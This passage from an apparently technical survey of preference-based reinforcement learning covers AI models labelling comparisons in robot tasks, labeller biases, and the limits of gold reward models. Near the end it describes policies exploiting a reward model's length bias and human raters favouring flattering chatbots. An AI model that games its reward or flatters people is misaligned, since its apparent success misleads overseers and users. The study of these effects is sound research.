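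The simulator also favoured answers in certain screen positions much more strongly than people did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate individuals better.

### Vision and language models as labellers in control tasks

In simulated robot tasks, an AI model can label the clips from a written description of the goal. Researchers can then check how good the labels were against the coded reward, which neither the labeller nor the agent sees. Text tasks don't allow this check.

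*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) had small vision-language models compare pairs of images and checked their answers against ground-truth labels computed for each task. Always choosing the same side gives 49.5% accuracy. Most models beat that, but some were close to it. In the four robot-arm tasks, they chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The second image was better in only about half the pairs, so this bias alone limits accuracy to about 70%. Showing the pairs in random order spreads the errors evenly but doesn't remove them.

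The method uses the learned values only for potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Even when the labels were close to chance accuracy, its agents did no worse than agents trained on the task's sparse reward alone. A method that used such labels as the whole reward did worse than those sparse-reward agents.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, let the models decline to answer. They tested five vision-language models on pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations and varied how far apart the two frames were:

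| Frames apart | Declined to answer | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

The models declined to answer or answered wrongly mostly on pairs that look alike, which is a simple case of the clip-dependent noise described earlier. Their accuracy may be lower in training, because an untrained robot's attempts don't move steadily towards the goal as a demonstration does.

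*SPEAR* chooses pairs by multiplying the predicted probability that the labeller can answer by the expected information from the answer. In a test on opening a drawer, this rule led to 81% success, compared with 21% for choosing pairs only by the reward network's uncertainty. The uncertain pairs were often ones the labeller couldn't judge. The test used a simulated labeller whose errors and refusals Wu and colleagues had fitted to the five models. The same approach could make simulated people more realistic.

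Averaged over six robot-arm tasks, *SPEAR* reached 88.9% success without any human or oracle labels. An earlier method that used the same vision-language model as labeller reached 65.1%, and PEBBLE with oracle labels reached only 51.4%. The gap with PEBBLE doesn't show that the model's labels were better than the oracle's, because *SPEAR* also starts training with a rough reward function written by an AI model and uses extra exploration, both of which PEBBLE lacked. In the drawer task, removing both from *SPEAR* cut success from 88% to 25%. The schedule also allowed only 40 comparisons per 10,000 steps, or about 4,000 in a million steps, whereas Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE at least 10,000 comparisons on robot-arm tasks.

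Wang and colleagues compared AI and oracle labels with more of the training held constant. In *PRIMT*, GPT-4o judges each pair several times from the recorded numbers and several times from selected images, in varying order, and a set of weighted rules combines the judgments. Agents trained on these labels were competitive with agents trained on oracle labels in eight tasks and did better in two, sweeping an object into a hole and inserting a peg. Here too the agents trained on AI labels had extra help, including example trajectories generated by GPT-4o, so part of their success came from better clips.

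AI models can also answer only the easy comparisons and leave the rest to a more reliable labeller. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, used a small model that scores how well an image matches a description of the task. Agents trained on its scores alone achieved no meaningful success. Their method turns the scores into preferences and sorts them with RIME's filter, but it sends some of the doubtful pairs to the oracle, whereas RIME would leave them out. The oracle's answers also improve the small model.

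With this division of labour, agents matched PEBBLE using 20% to 50% as many oracle labels. When the small model had already been adapted to a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer, 10% to 25% were enough. When the large model Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the oracle, the method needed half as many of Gemini's labels. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the savings with human labellers, whose errors would affect both the reward network and the small model.

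Large models can take as long as people to label a comparison, or longer. Gemini took about 5 seconds per comparison and the model in *SPEAR* about 30, while the people hired in 2017 took 3 to 5. But software can label many comparisons at once, and there is no need to wait for a person to be available.

### When the reference is itself learned

A game's score is an exact count of points, even if people want something other than points, whereas a gold model's score is a prediction fitted to a limited set of human comparisons. The experiment treats that prediction as correct, including any errors. Suppose the gold model overrates long answers. A proxy trained on its labels would learn to prefer length, the policy would write longer answers, and the gold model would score them highly, so training would appear to have succeeded. A second proxy without this bias would get a lower score because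 it judged long answers more accurately.

The gold-model design therefore measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and human judgement. That second gap probably widens with optimisation, because the best of 60,000 answers is an unusual text and a reward model is least reliable on texts unlike those it was trained on. True quality could therefore start to decline earlier than the gold score suggests.

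In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues measured such a gap by also having people judge the finished models. In the simulated evaluation, PPO training on the noisy simulated labels raised the win rate against a fixed rival from 37% to 47%. In the human evaluation, the best model trained this way had a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the model it started from. PPO training on human labels raised the human-judged win rate to 55%, so PPO itself could improve the model.

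Checks against human judgments can also miss a bias in the reference, because people may share it. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Participants also preferred more flattering chatbots, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. A gold model trained on such choices would predict them better if it rewarded flattery, but the experiment's scores would not measure whether users were better off.

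Robotics tasks can be easier to evaluate, even when nobody has coded a reward, because their outcomes can be visible. Wu and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task, all answered by a vision-language model. An observer can see whether the drawer is open, but an essay or a piece of advice often has no comparable event to observe, so someone has to judge its quality.
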